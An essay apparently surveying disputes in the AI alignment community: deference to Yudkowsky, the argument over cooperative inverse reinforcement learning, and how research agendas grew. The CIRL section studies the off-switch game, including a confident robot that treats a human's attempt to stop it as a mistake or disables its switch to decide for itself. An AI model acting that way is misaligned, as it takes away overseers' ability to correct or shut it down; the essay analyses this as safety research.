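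After these concessions, only the post's warning to correct for overconfidence remains, and several of Garfinkel's critics agreed with it. One of them considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, with the possible exception of Bostrom. This commenter still advised readers to move towards Yudkowsky's conclusions without adopting his numbers, and so to think "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance of doom was 99%.

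### Originality or calibration?

Ngo, whose series on AGI is among those the Alignment Forum recommends, downvoted Garfinkel's post and wrote a long reply. He agreed that many people put too much weight on Yudkowsky's views and that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but he thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. In Ngo's view, people thinking about a new subject have so many possible ideas to choose from that they defer mainly to find out which ones deserve attention. They should therefore look for someone who comes up with important ideas early, even if that person gives those ideas too high a probability. Ngo argued that most researchers have no embarrassing predictions on record because they never made any big claims, and that anyone who does make them should expect a mixed record.

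Ngo also argued that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and that this shift was more compelling evidence than anything in Garfinkel's post. But if many people moved because they trusted Yudkowsky, their agreement adds little evidence beyond his own opinion, and whether they did was part of the dispute. Ngo would need cases of people who changed their minds after examining the arguments themselves. Garfinkel mentioned one possible case, Karnofsky, who had publicly dismissed worries about AI before he came to share them.

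In his answer to Ngo, Garfinkel happily granted that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker, but he distinguished this from having unusually trustworthy probabilities. He said that the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously, so the main remaining question was how big the risk was, and that it mattered a great deal whether it was 5% or 99%.

Shah objected that Ngo was thinking like a researcher, who needs ideas, whereas a funder has to decide what to do now, and that decision can depend on the probabilities. Shah's example was work to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone anyway, that work helps in only one case out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believed, the work keeps more than half its value. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand, and another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate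 was around 95%. Even that would reduce the value of the work to a twentieth.

Ngo answered that a funder should let people who share Yudkowsky's general worldview spend part of her money and people with other worldviews spend the rest, rather than adopt Yudkowsky's probability herself. The following month, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Ngo (2022) explained why he preferred this to averaging everyone's probabilities. He imagined a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks she would get in but regret going, and another thinks she would love it but not get in.

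Suppose one adviser gives a student a 90% chance of getting into MIT and a 10% chance of being happy there if she goes, while a second adviser reverses the figures. Each thinks she has a 9% chance of ending up happy at MIT. If she averages their answers to each question, she gets 50% for both, which makes a 25% chance overall. Deferring to both advisers has made her much more hopeful than either of them. If she had asked them what to do instead, both would have told her not to put much effort into the application.

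Ngo also worried that if a community scores people on their probabilities, the high scorers may be those who say little or report a blend of other people's opinions. If everyone then defers to them, people end up "deferring to people who are deferring to people", and those who think for themselves in public lose influence because they have more mistakes on record.

He acknowledged that his proposal is hard to put into practice, because it is harder to tell whether someone's advice would have worked than whether their predictions came true. He therefore expected people to keep using predictions as a rough guide. Shah pointed out that the funder would still have to decide how large a share each view should get. Cutting Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% would redirect a fifth of all her resources, and a post like Garfinkel's could reasonably influence that decision.

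Ngo had the better argument about what to read. A student who ignored Yudkowsky because he was wrong about nanotechnology would miss many of the ideas that everyone else in the field is discussing. But Garfinkel's thesis was about risk estimates, and Ngo mostly conceded it, since his own method begins by correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence. The thread also shows that people could criticize even the most famous person on the forums. When Garfinkel published a list of Yudkowsky's mistakes, one commenter was surprised that the rules allowed it, but other users defended Garfinkel's right to post it and some well-known researchers debated it at length.

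### The dispute over graceful deference

Three years later two LessWrong users argued about whether people who had deferred to Yudkowsky could have avoided doing so. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, had published *The problem of graceful deference* by 12 November 2025. He believed that Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on the risk of extinction from AGI, but that following him had done damage. In his view, the people around Yudkowsky had put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. He blamed this on deference, since a group that follows one person will repeat that person's mistakes.

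Benson-Tilsen considered some deference unavoidable, because nobody can be an expert on vaccines, tariffs, food safety and the design of minds all at once. He suggested that people could defer with less harm if they stayed open to approaches they would not choose themselves and said when they were relying on somebody else. His example was the widespread belief that AGI is less than a decade away. If people admitted that they believed it because Alice and Bob did, he could criticise Alice's and Bob's reasons instead of attacking "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

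Dai, whose comment on this post reached the front page through an early strong upvote, rejected the premise that Yudkowsky was the best strategist. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky had made several mistakes that were obvious at the time. Yudkowsky had planned to win by building a safe AGI first, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race, and had believed that a small team could win while also solving alignment. He had also expected quicker progress on hard problems such as decision theory, and had focused on one kind of AI catastrophe at the expense of others. Dai held Yudkowsky largely responsible for other people's deference, because he wrote with great confidence and did not explicitly push back when people relied on him too much. Garfinkel, by contrast, had credited Yudkowsky with often warning against deference.

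Dai mainly argued that nobody had needed to defer on these questions. An ordinary person has no time to become an expert on tariffs, he said, but someone planning to spend a career on AI risk could have begun by studying the strategy. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question was hard enough to fill a career, and that he had been "just a kid" when he started. Dai replied that Yudkowsky had also been young and had started from scratch, while later researchers could build on his writings. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions, and that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the strategy as well.

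The argument then turned to what Benson-Tilsen had meant. He said that he had never defended deferring to Yudkowsky, and that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. He had picked Yudkowsky as an example to show that deference went badly even when people chose the best person. Dai admitted that he had partly misunderstood, but he pointed to a passage in which Benson-Tilsen had written that people could avoid the failure just by saying that they were deferring, without having to stop. Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts, accusing him of "grossly negligent reading comprehension", and later withdrew the accusation as unfair.

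Before that, Dai had asked what caused Benson-Tilsen and others to defer, and whether it was their age, human nature, or being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question but off-topic. He agreed that age played a part, and said that following others is also how people stay in step with their group. Being paid, he said, had made him feel more obliged to think for himself. Another commenter brought up Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Deferring* (2022), which distinguishes following people because they know better from following them because one is expected to. A junior researcher at MIRI could have had both reasons for working on decision theory, and might have found them hard to separate.

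Dai was right that someone with a whole career to spend on AI risk had time to examine the strategy, and he had published objections they could have read. But his objections look more obvious in hindsight than they would have to a student in 2010, who had no easy way to tell which of the many people objecting to Yudkowsky were right. Benson-Tilsen's position is more convincing for researchers in their first year than for those who have been in the field for a decade.

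### Would saying so have been enough?

If researchers in 2016 had said openly that they were working on decision theory because Yudkowsky was, a newcomer might have looked for people who disagreed with him, and a funder might have funded research into other approaches. But the researchers would still have been working on decision theory, and someone would still have had to check whether it was the right choice.

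Saying whom one follows takes little effort, and Clarke gave examples that are much more informative than "median 2040". A person can say that she put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but doesn't know whether she accepts all its assumptions. She can say that she follows Cotra because Cotra seems to have thought about the subject most, or that she has no view and doesn't know whom to trust.

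One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post worried that people might use such statements to avoid an argument. The reader thought it was healthy to respond to a challenge by offering the best case for a position and seeing whether it survives, even if that case is not why one believes it. The reader suggested naming the real cause of the belief and then giving the best argument for it. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and thought people could usually do both if they felt less pressure to pretend that they had thought everything through for themselves.

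People may also not know when they are deferring. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's post, described what happens when someone hears that AGI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons. The listener thinks the reasons persuaded him, but he accepted them because of who was speaking. He has also heard only the reasons the speaker chose to pass on, and may never hear the counterarguments. He would sincerely report an independent impression, and would have answered "myself" in Clarke's survey.

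Emrik also pointed out that it is hard to keep an independent impression separate from a final opinion, because the two "bleed into each other over time". To avoid starting a cascade, one forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum usually publishes probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring, and explains that taking other people's views into account would give them a somewhat wider range of dates and a later median. But they found it hard to separate the two views completely, because they had formed even their own by talking to many other people.

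## Did the forum community give cooperative inverse reinforcement learning a fair hearing?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, argued on Twitter over several days that LessWrong's alignment community drives away people with academic training. His main example was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he had helped develop as a graduate student at Berkeley. CIRL is a mathematical description of a machine that tries to serve a person without knowing exactly what she wants. He said people from LessWrong had then spent ten years refuting a claim he never made. Habryka, replying for the site, said few ideas in the field had received more attention.

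The exchange probably took place in 2025, since one participant mentioned the two years or so since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The complaint is the best documented of its kind, because the papers are public and several people who knew the work at the time joined the discussion.

### A game with a hidden goal

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. A program that sees a driver slow down near schools might infer that she cares about safety as well as speed. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues turned this into a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on numbers that only the human can see, such as the weight she gives to safety, so the robot has a reason to watch her closely and she has a reason to act in ways that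 teach it.

The definition lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, how those actions change the world, and the goals the human might have. It doesn't specify how to build the robot, and even small games are hard to solve. The first method turned the game into a standard planning problem, but the number of options to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human chose actions that taught the robot her goal, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

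Most of the trouble came from applying cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to the off switch. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky and two colleagues tried to design an agent without this incentive, but at best they could make it indifferent to being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked what would happen if the robot was unsure of the human's goal.

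Suppose the robot is considering an action that would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. It can also tell the human its plan and leave the off switch alone. If she knows what she wants and chooses rationally, she will allow the action when it is good and press the switch when it is bad, so the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, which is 4 more than if the robot acts at once.

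This robot leaves the switch alone without being programmed to obey, because it can learn something from her decision. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, the robot would learn nothing from her decision, and waiting would be worth only 1. It would then do better to act at once.

### What happens once the robot is sure

Critics of CIRL objected that this incentive disappears as the robot learns. They called this the problem of fully updated deference, after a page on Arbital, a website of explanations to which Yudkowsky contributed. A robot that has learned all it can about the human's goal no longer needs her to tell it whether an action is good. In the example, the robot's gain from asking shrinks as it becomes more confident, and if the human sometimes makes mistakes, it turns into a loss:

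| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Value of asking a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the last column, the robot gains by asking only if it is more likely than the human to be wrong. Seeing her reach for the switch may not change its decision. If it is 99% confident that it is right and knows that she errs 10% of the time, it will still be about 92% confident afterward.

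This would be harmless if the robot had learned what she wanted, but it may be confident and wrong. If its designers left her true goal off the list of possibilities, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to it, and it may treat her attempts to stop it as mistakes. Ryan Carey developed a version of this criticism in a 2018 workshop paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

The original work already contained much of the objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot's incentive to defer to a human falls to zero as it becomes certain, and that a certain robot will let a human decide only if she is perfectly rational. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and said it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They also warned designers against preserving the incentive by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence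 justifies, because that would make it less useful.

Their conclusion described the case that worried critics most. They had assumed that the robot could learn about the goal only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. In the example, a robot that could learn the truth this way would do better to disable the switch first, since it would expect a payoff of 6, compared with 5 from asking a human who errs 10% of the time.

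The critics were right about the mathematics, and Hadfield-Menell agreed with them. They disagreed about what he and his colleagues had claimed.

### A language for stating problems

Hadfield-Menell said he had intended CIRL as a language for describing a class of alignment problems precisely, so that researchers could compare ideas. He thought the problems in this class could probably be solved, but he never claimed that CIRL solved them or that they covered all of alignment. He concluded from CIRL that anyone proposing a solution should be able to explain how the machine stays suitably uncertain about its goal.

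He would have been happy if people had responded that uncertainty about goals is important but not enough, and then researched what else is needed. Instead, he said, people used the framework to argue that the work was a dead end. They came to his lab and found him at workshops and conferences to persuade him that CIRL was not a solution to alignment. When he told them he had never thought it was, few believed him. He estimated that he had spent about 50 hours explaining the idea to people from LessWrong, many of whom eventually came round, and he called those who did engage "typically wonderful".

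Hadfield-Menell blamed deference. He said Yudkowsky had been very worried that people would take the work to mean that uncertainty about preferences solves alignment, and that others adopted this interpretation without checking it. He also thought the community held an almost religious belief that advanced AI must be perfectly rational and know its own goal, which would make alignment impossible from the start. He offered no evidence of what the people who argued with him had read or why they held their views, so this is his guess about their motives.

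Hadfield-Menell did offer one criticism that readers can check. Carey had said that he was relaxing an assumption in earlier work to allow for a robot with the wrong model of the human's goal, which suggested that the earlier work had ignored this possibility. But Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli had analysed it in a 2017 paper that Carey cited. If Hadfield-Menell's account of the passage is fair, Carey overlooked part of a paper he was criticising, and Russell's public statements can't explain that oversight.

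Hadfield-Menell had begun with the story of an economist who published a paper on alignment while Hadfield-Menell was in graduate school. The paper argued that a conclusion about alignment followed if a certain assumption held, and readers could have taken the paper to imply that the problem was easier than Yudkowsky believed. When the economist posted about it on LessWrong, according to Hadfield-Menell, everyone attacked the assumption and nobody discussed the theory. The economist asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, never worked on alignment again.

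No one else can verify this. Hadfield-Menell would not name the economist or link to the post, because he thought that was not his place. Habryka asked for the link and guessed that the story was "largely misrepresentative", since he considered LessWrong unusually good at separating an argument from its assumptions. He later said that the economist probably hadn't deserved the response he got, but that years of moderating had taught him to distrust one-sided summaries by people with a grievance. Without the post, readers can't tell whether commenters misunderstood the theory, or understood it and thought the assumption too unlikely to be interesting.

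### Habryka's reply

Habryka found it absurd to say that LessWrong had dismissed CIRL. By his count, the site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it. At least five researchers had worked on it full-time for many years, and he thought it had occupied at least a few percent of the field's best people, which he considered too many. He had read the original paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject, including 30 hours of conversations with Shah and others.

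Habryka also said that critics had mostly been answering Russell. Russell was much better known than his student, had written a popular book, *Human Compatible*, and presented CIRL as a new framework for developing AI. In Habryka's view, Russell talked as if CIRL solved large parts of the alignment problem, and he did not respond to objections. Habryka compared the situation to a paper on nuclear deterrence whose more famous author tells everyone that the problem is solved and the government should adopt the plan. In that case, he said, the other author should not be surprised when people argue with him about the plan.

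In one of the statements Habryka quoted, Russell or a colleague claimed that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This is stronger than the result in *The Off-Switch Game*, because it leaves out the human's mistakes. The 99% confident robot in the table is still uncertain, but it would rather act than ask a human who errs 10% of the time. People who objected to the claim were correcting an exaggeration.

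The paper was more careful, though Hadfield-Menell somewhat understated its ambitions. He said its strongest claim was that giving machines a suitable amount of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs. But he and his colleagues also wrote that CIRL "naturally leads to corrigible incentives", meaning incentives to accept correction, and that their results suggested a general approach to building systems that seek human oversight. These statements fall well short of claiming to have solved alignment, but they make CIRL sound like more than a language for stating problems. A reader who had just heard one of Russell's talks could easily have taken the paper as support for a proposed solution.

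Habryka's last point was that Hadfield-Menell had never explained himself on LessWrong. A search of five or ten minutes turned up no comments by him on the subject. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there and said he saw no reason to, since he had explained the idea to many of the site's users in person and had seen how key figures treated academics who did post. Habryka replied that he could answer for what happened in comment threads but knew much less about private conversations. He believed a post from Hadfield-Menell would have received a detailed and mostly good response.

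Hadfield-Menell also wanted people to judge a paper by what it claims and to criticise a misleading book or press release separately. Habryka said he would judge ideas using everything he knew, including what co-authors said elsewhere. Habryka's approach makes sense for someone deciding whether to work on CIRL, because talks and books often explain the purpose of a theory better than the paper does. But it is a poor justification for telling an author that his paper makes a claim it does not contain, especially after he has denied making it.

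Hadfield-Menell was not always fair to Habryka either. He paraphrased Habryka as saying that it was good for the community to misinterpret the work on purpose because of Russell's public comments. Habryka had defended taking those comments into account, not misinterpreting the work, and he objected strongly to the paraphrase. When another participant said that work like Russell's did not seem to reduce the risk from AI much, Hadfield-Menell asked for their criticisms. They said they wouldn't be keen to fund more work on CIRL, mainly because developers don't train frontier models that way, and he told them they were not a serious person.

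### Who misread CIRL?

Lawrence Chan gave the most useful account. He had been a graduate student at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Chan agreed with Habryka that Russell had spoken about CIRL much more than Hadfield-Menell had, and in different terms, and that Hadfield-Menell had not made his case on LessWrong. But he did not think the site had engaged with the idea very well or charitably. He guessed that the typical commenter, unlike Habryka and a few others, had not read the paper or had read it only after other people had prejudiced them against it. He thought such commenters largely determined which posts and comments rose.

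Chan partly blamed MIRI, whose people he thought had been relatively uncharitable about both papers, in person and in writing on LessWrong and Arbital. He also blamed CHAI for not trying very hard to explain the idea. Around 2017, Hadfield-Menell told Chan how he meant people to use it, but Chan never wrote it up. Chan thought that about 25 hours of work could have made a big difference, particularly if someone had used CIRL to analyse a proposal that LessWrong readers already cared about. Readers would have found it easier to believe that the framework was meant for such analysis if they had seen it produce something useful.

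Even some people at CHAI treated CIRL as a solution or a method. Chan pointed to a colleague's post, *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, and skimmed the lab's papers from 2017 to 2019. He judged that seven used CIRL as a framework and three came closer to using it as an algorithm, though he said one of the three, by Malik and colleagues, might count as theory.

People outside LessWrong made the same mistake. Although Hadfield-Menell said he had no trouble explaining CIRL to academics, and that even those who paid it little attention understood it from the paper, Chan remembered machine-learning reviewers doing much worse. He said they had panned one paper that offered a framework because they judged it as an algorithm, and he recalled others complaining that a paper he had worked on contained no new algorithm. He called the rate at which reviewers grasped the distinction between a framework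 and an algorithm "embarrassingly low".

Published work also supports both readings of CIRL. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with introducing a problem, which is how he wanted CIRL understood. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the game as part of an "uncertainty approach" to making safe agents, which is closer to how his critics understood CIRL.

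The 2017 analysis is a good counterexample to the claim that people around MIRI refused to take the work seriously, because it grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx series. It called the original paper's assumptions about what the robot believes and how the human errs unrealistic. It then worked out what the robot would do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Hadfield-Menell had said he never minded people calling his assumptions unrealistic, so long as they were willing to do something with the theory, as this analysis did.

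Later academic work also cited the critics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites the Arbital page on fully updated deference and Carey's workshop paper alongside the original work. Hadfield-Menell had said Carey's paper would not get past peer review anywhere, but later researchers found it worth citing, whether or not they agreed with it.

Andrew Critch, an alignment researcher who went to work at Berkeley in 2017, supported Hadfield-Menell's memory of that period. He had repeatedly corrected strange misinterpretations of CIRL among fans of LessWrong and MIRI, which was part of why he sought Hadfield-Menell out. Critch also described a general habit that closely fits this case. When someone writes on LessWrong that a measure might help, or that a good future requires it, he said, commenters reliably reply that it won't be enough, and other readers seldom point out that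 nobody said it would be. He advised authors to begin by saying that their idea is not enough to save the world, which he thought would prevent about three-quarters of such replies. He found the habit forgivable, given what was at stake, and thought the site had become more welcoming since GPT-4.

Many of Russell's students may have agreed with his critics on the substance. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the community, had written about a debate between Russell and Yudkowsky over these ideas. Chan reported that a graduate student at CHAI had run an informal survey in which two-thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky. Chan's account is second-hand and the survey was probably small, but the result makes it harder to attribute the criticism of Russell to hostility towards academics. Chan added that Russell's real views were more nuanced than his public statements.

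### A pessimistic agent and an answer from "the Wise"

Hadfield-Menell's complaint prompted other researchers to describe their own experiences. Michael Cohen had designed an agent that plans for the worst of the possibilities it considers plausible, and proved, under certain assumptions, that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. The readers he had in mind believed that no such result was possible, yet showed almost no curiosity about it. They pointed out that nobody could run the agent in practice, that it would need too much data, and that the proof assumed the true description of the world was among those the agent considered. These are serious limitations, but Cohen was struck that nobody seemed interested in whether researchers could overcome them.

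Cohen said nobody had been rude to him. He suspected readers were looking for reasons to dismiss the result because accepting it would have meant lowering their estimate of the chance of doom. Habryka thought the paper was too dense, as Cohen had warned when he posted about it on LessWrong. He said equally dense papers with alarming conclusions also got little attention, and he offered to look into presenting the work more accessibly.

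Habryka's explanation is plausible, since a theorem that takes days to read will have few readers whatever it proves. Neither Habryka nor Cohen had tested it by comparing the responses to equally technical posts with hopeful and alarming conclusions. In any case, Cohen wanted more people to discuss his work, unlike Hadfield-Menell, who wanted people to stop coming to argue with him about his.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, gave the example of outright dismissal. He had co-written a post arguing that people usually treat the alignment problems at different boundaries, such as those between an AI and its user or between an AI company and society, as separate, when there is a good chance that they strongly affect one another. Yudkowsky's reply began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit thought Yudkowsky had rejected the premise without considering what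 would follow if it were true, which was what Hadfield-Menell said had happened to the economist. Kulveit could easily imagine a newcomer leaving after such a response to a first post.

Habryka agreed that the comment was rude and disliked Yudkowsky's framing. He did not think the comment made the mistake in question, because Yudkowsky was explaining why one of the boundaries differed from the others, which is reasonable within the post's own framework. But he conceded that well-known LessWrong contributors too often call things obvious, or widely known to be false, to put people down.

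Hadfield-Menell described Yudkowsky's comment as the top comment, but Kulveit said that it had not been at the top before the Twitter exchange. Its score on the Alignment Forum had then been 1, which he took to mean that experienced users had downvoted it. The score rose after he linked to the comment, probably because people were taking sides. Yudkowsky's senior status did not protect him from other members' disapproval, though a newcomer who received such a reply might not have noticed the score.

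Moderators have sometimes acted against contempt too. One comment on the Alignment Forum suggested that people who used a certain style of argument might be too stupid to build anything dangerous, and it ended up visible only on LessWrong. Someone replied that many alignment agendas seem basically mistaken to people working on other agendas, so for the Forum to be useful to more than one group, users would have to avoid sniping and discuss those objections more carefully.

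Kulveit suggested that Hadfield-Menell was treating three groups as one: everyone who uses LessWrong, whom Kulveit considered diverse and often critical of the site; a core of people close to MIRI's way of thinking; and people who identify with LessWrong and copy the core's tastes. He thought the complaint was mostly wrong about users in general and most accurate about the third group. Hadfield-Menell said this made sense to him. He had found many ordinary users thoughtful and curious, including several who disagreed with him during the exchange.

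### What can a hundred posts show?

Habryka's figures are good evidence that the community did not ignore CIRL, but much weaker evidence about whether it understood CIRL. If the first few critics misread the paper as a claim to have solved alignment, and later critics learned about it from them, 100 posts could all repeat the same mistake. The posts could equally be careful discussions of the version Russell was promoting. To find out, someone would have to read a sample and record whether each objection applied to the papers, to Russell's public statements, or to neither, and nobody in the exchange had done this.

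Even after more than 50 hours on CIRL, though far fewer on the off-switch paper than on the original one, Habryka had missed an aspect of the off-switch paper. Daniel Filan, a former CHAI student, pointed it out to him late in the exchange, which helped him see what Hadfield-Menell had meant. Habryka then wrote that he had not seen much engagement with this way of using CIRL, that he found this sad, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. He took this as proof that readers need more context than a paper provides. It is also evidence that a community can discuss an idea for years without noticing what its author thought it was for.

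Hadfield-Menell did not read this concession. Habryka had begun his reply by questioning how widely academics follow the norms Hadfield-Menell had described, and Hadfield-Menell stopped reading there because he had said he was speaking only about his own field. Habryka, who had spent over an hour writing the reply, responded with an insult.

A post by Hadfield-Menell would probably have helped, as Habryka said, but the site already carried some of what Hadfield-Menell wanted people to know. Shah had explained in his series on value learning that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system". He also linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a definition of how a human and a robot can be rational together. The series is one of four that the Alignment Forum recommends to newcomers, so the clarification was prominent. Chan inferred that the misunderstanding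 was widespread, since Shah had needed to include the clarification.

Around 2021 Daniel Filan also posted a long interview with Hadfield-Menell about assistance games, another name for this kind of work, as part of *AXRP*, a series of podcast transcripts on LessWrong. It received 22 karma and one comment. The transcripts of the seven earlier episodes drew between none and 12 comments, and the one with Shah drew none, so Hadfield-Menell was not singled out. But the interview gave readers an easy way to learn what he thought, and very few of them had anything to ask him.

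The record therefore supports part of Hadfield-Menell's complaint. People on LessWrong gave CIRL plenty of attention and raised an objection that was correct, important, and fair to Russell's public claims. They paid much less attention to Hadfield-Menell's account of it, even though a senior figure had put that account in the Forum's standard reading. If he remembers the private conversations accurately, many people also kept attributing to him a view he had disowned. Critch and Chan make his memory more credible, although they are also his former colleagues.

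Nobody barred Hadfield-Menell from LessWrong, and he never tested how its users would treat him. Habryka's search for his comments could not show this either, because a researcher who stays away leaves no comments. Hadfield-Menell guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with the site would have an experience like his. He had no data to support this guess, and the people who came forward to agree with him were the ones most likely to have a complaint. His experience still affects how often he cites the site and whether he recommends it to his students.

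## Did research agendas rise and fall with the views of senior figures?

The dispute over CIRL cannot show whether senior figures generally decided which agendas grew and which shrank. Their influence should be easier to judge from agendas that grew despite the forum founders' disapproval or stayed small despite their approval. But every agenda also needs salaries and computing power, and a company that provides both can make an idea popular without help from LessWrong.

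It isn't always clear who leads an agenda, or whether anyone does. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual survey of the field that draws on a year of alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of the field and spent about two hours on each entry. In the *Methodology*, they group work into one agenda if it shares methods, aims, or leaders and collaborators. They call Anthropic's research on "circuits" inside neural networks very coherent, but describe "iterative alignment", the gradual improvement of existing models, as enormous and "leaderless". A few people's opinions could plausibly steer the circuits work, but it is much harder to name anyone whose opinion steers iterative alignment.

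### An agenda MIRI thought hopeless

Christiano did some of his early work in MIRI's style, including several papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal reasoners and decision-makers. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) traces Christiano's later change of direction through his public writing. Christiano thought people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, for example by enlarging existing neural networks. He called this "prosaic AGI" and argued that researchers could already do useful work on aligning it.

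Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. They expected a safe AI to require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and feared disaster if AGI arrived before anyone had that understanding. Their opposition lasted, and in July 2022 Soares went through a long list of other people's plans on LessWrong and argued that most of them missed the hardest parts of the problem. A few weeks earlier, Christiano had posted a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky.

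By then the learning-based approach was thriving. Christiano, Amodei and others had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They first applied it to simple behaviours in toy environments, then to language models, and ChatGPT later used it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists four canonical papers on technical alignment, each with more than 1,000 citations. All four are about training models to behave as people want, and Christiano was the first author of the oldest. The agenda would not appear on such a list if MIRI's disapproval had stopped it, though the selection rests partly on expert judgement and so doesn't measure the agenda's share of the field.

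Yudkowsky and MIRI therefore had no veto. But Christiano was a senior figure too, and perhaps an agenda only needed one.

Some evidence that research agendas followed the views of senior figures comes from three proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their human overseers. Around 2018 Christiano favoured iterated amplification, which would combine many models trained to imitate people into a more capable but still safe system. Geoffrey Irving proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Jan Leike proposed training AI assistants to help people evaluate more advanced systems. According to Ngo, the three may have been equivalent, yet alignment researchers discussed Christiano's by far the most. Ngo calls Christiano's arguments for it "notoriously opaque" and thinks that only debate has produced substantial theoretical results.

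If that is right, the merits of amplification do not explain the extra attention. Christiano's reputation might, but so might the fact that he had written about his ideas at length. Yudkowsky had argued that amplification hid the hard part of the problem in how the combined models would interact, but the discussion continued.

This attention produced little research on amplification inside the companies. Ngo says that the engineering immediately diverged from the theory, and he knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled work on supervising advanced AI, neither of which got far. RLHF, which its developers had justified as a first step towards such methods, kept growing.

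RLHF spread partly because it made products better. Raters preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had only learned from examples. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the small model had probably been fitted too closely to the raters' tastes. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues instead of using RLHF. Ngo disagrees. If RLHF did help to sell chatbots, companies had a reason to pay for it regardless of what anyone on LessWrong thought.

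The forums probably had more power over theory than over applied work. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected the field's papers and posts and found the field growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work appeared mostly as preprints. Theorists whom the forum ignored had few other readers, since they lacked the audience that engineers with good results could find at machine learning conferences.

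### Senior figures inside the companies

A few people's opinions can hold back a research approach even where karma plays no part, as happened at DeepMind. Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls that its most senior scientists, especially Hassabis and David Silver, had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI. The few people there who took AGI seriously mostly believed that an AI had to learn by acting in some kind of world, so they trained virtual characters in simulations. DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT language models.

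Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he argued that language already contained much of what people had learned from the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis admitted that he had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy. Irving's idea was unwelcome and needed a well-placed advocate, as critics say unwelcome ideas do on the forums, but the people he had to persuade controlled budgets.

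A company can also discourage an agenda without anyone arguing against it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. The employee said a researcher who expected not to get permission to publish would wonder, "Why would I pour all this time into it?"

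Christiano's reputation may have led people to trust OpenAI's plans in a way he did not intend. He had predicted that AI would improve more gradually than Yudkowsky expected, and Ngo thinks events have proved him right. But because Christiano worked at OpenAI, Ngo says, people also took his success as evidence for the company's research directions and overall strategy. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from that period, only an endorsement of its safety team. Yet Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2.

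### Mechanistic interpretability

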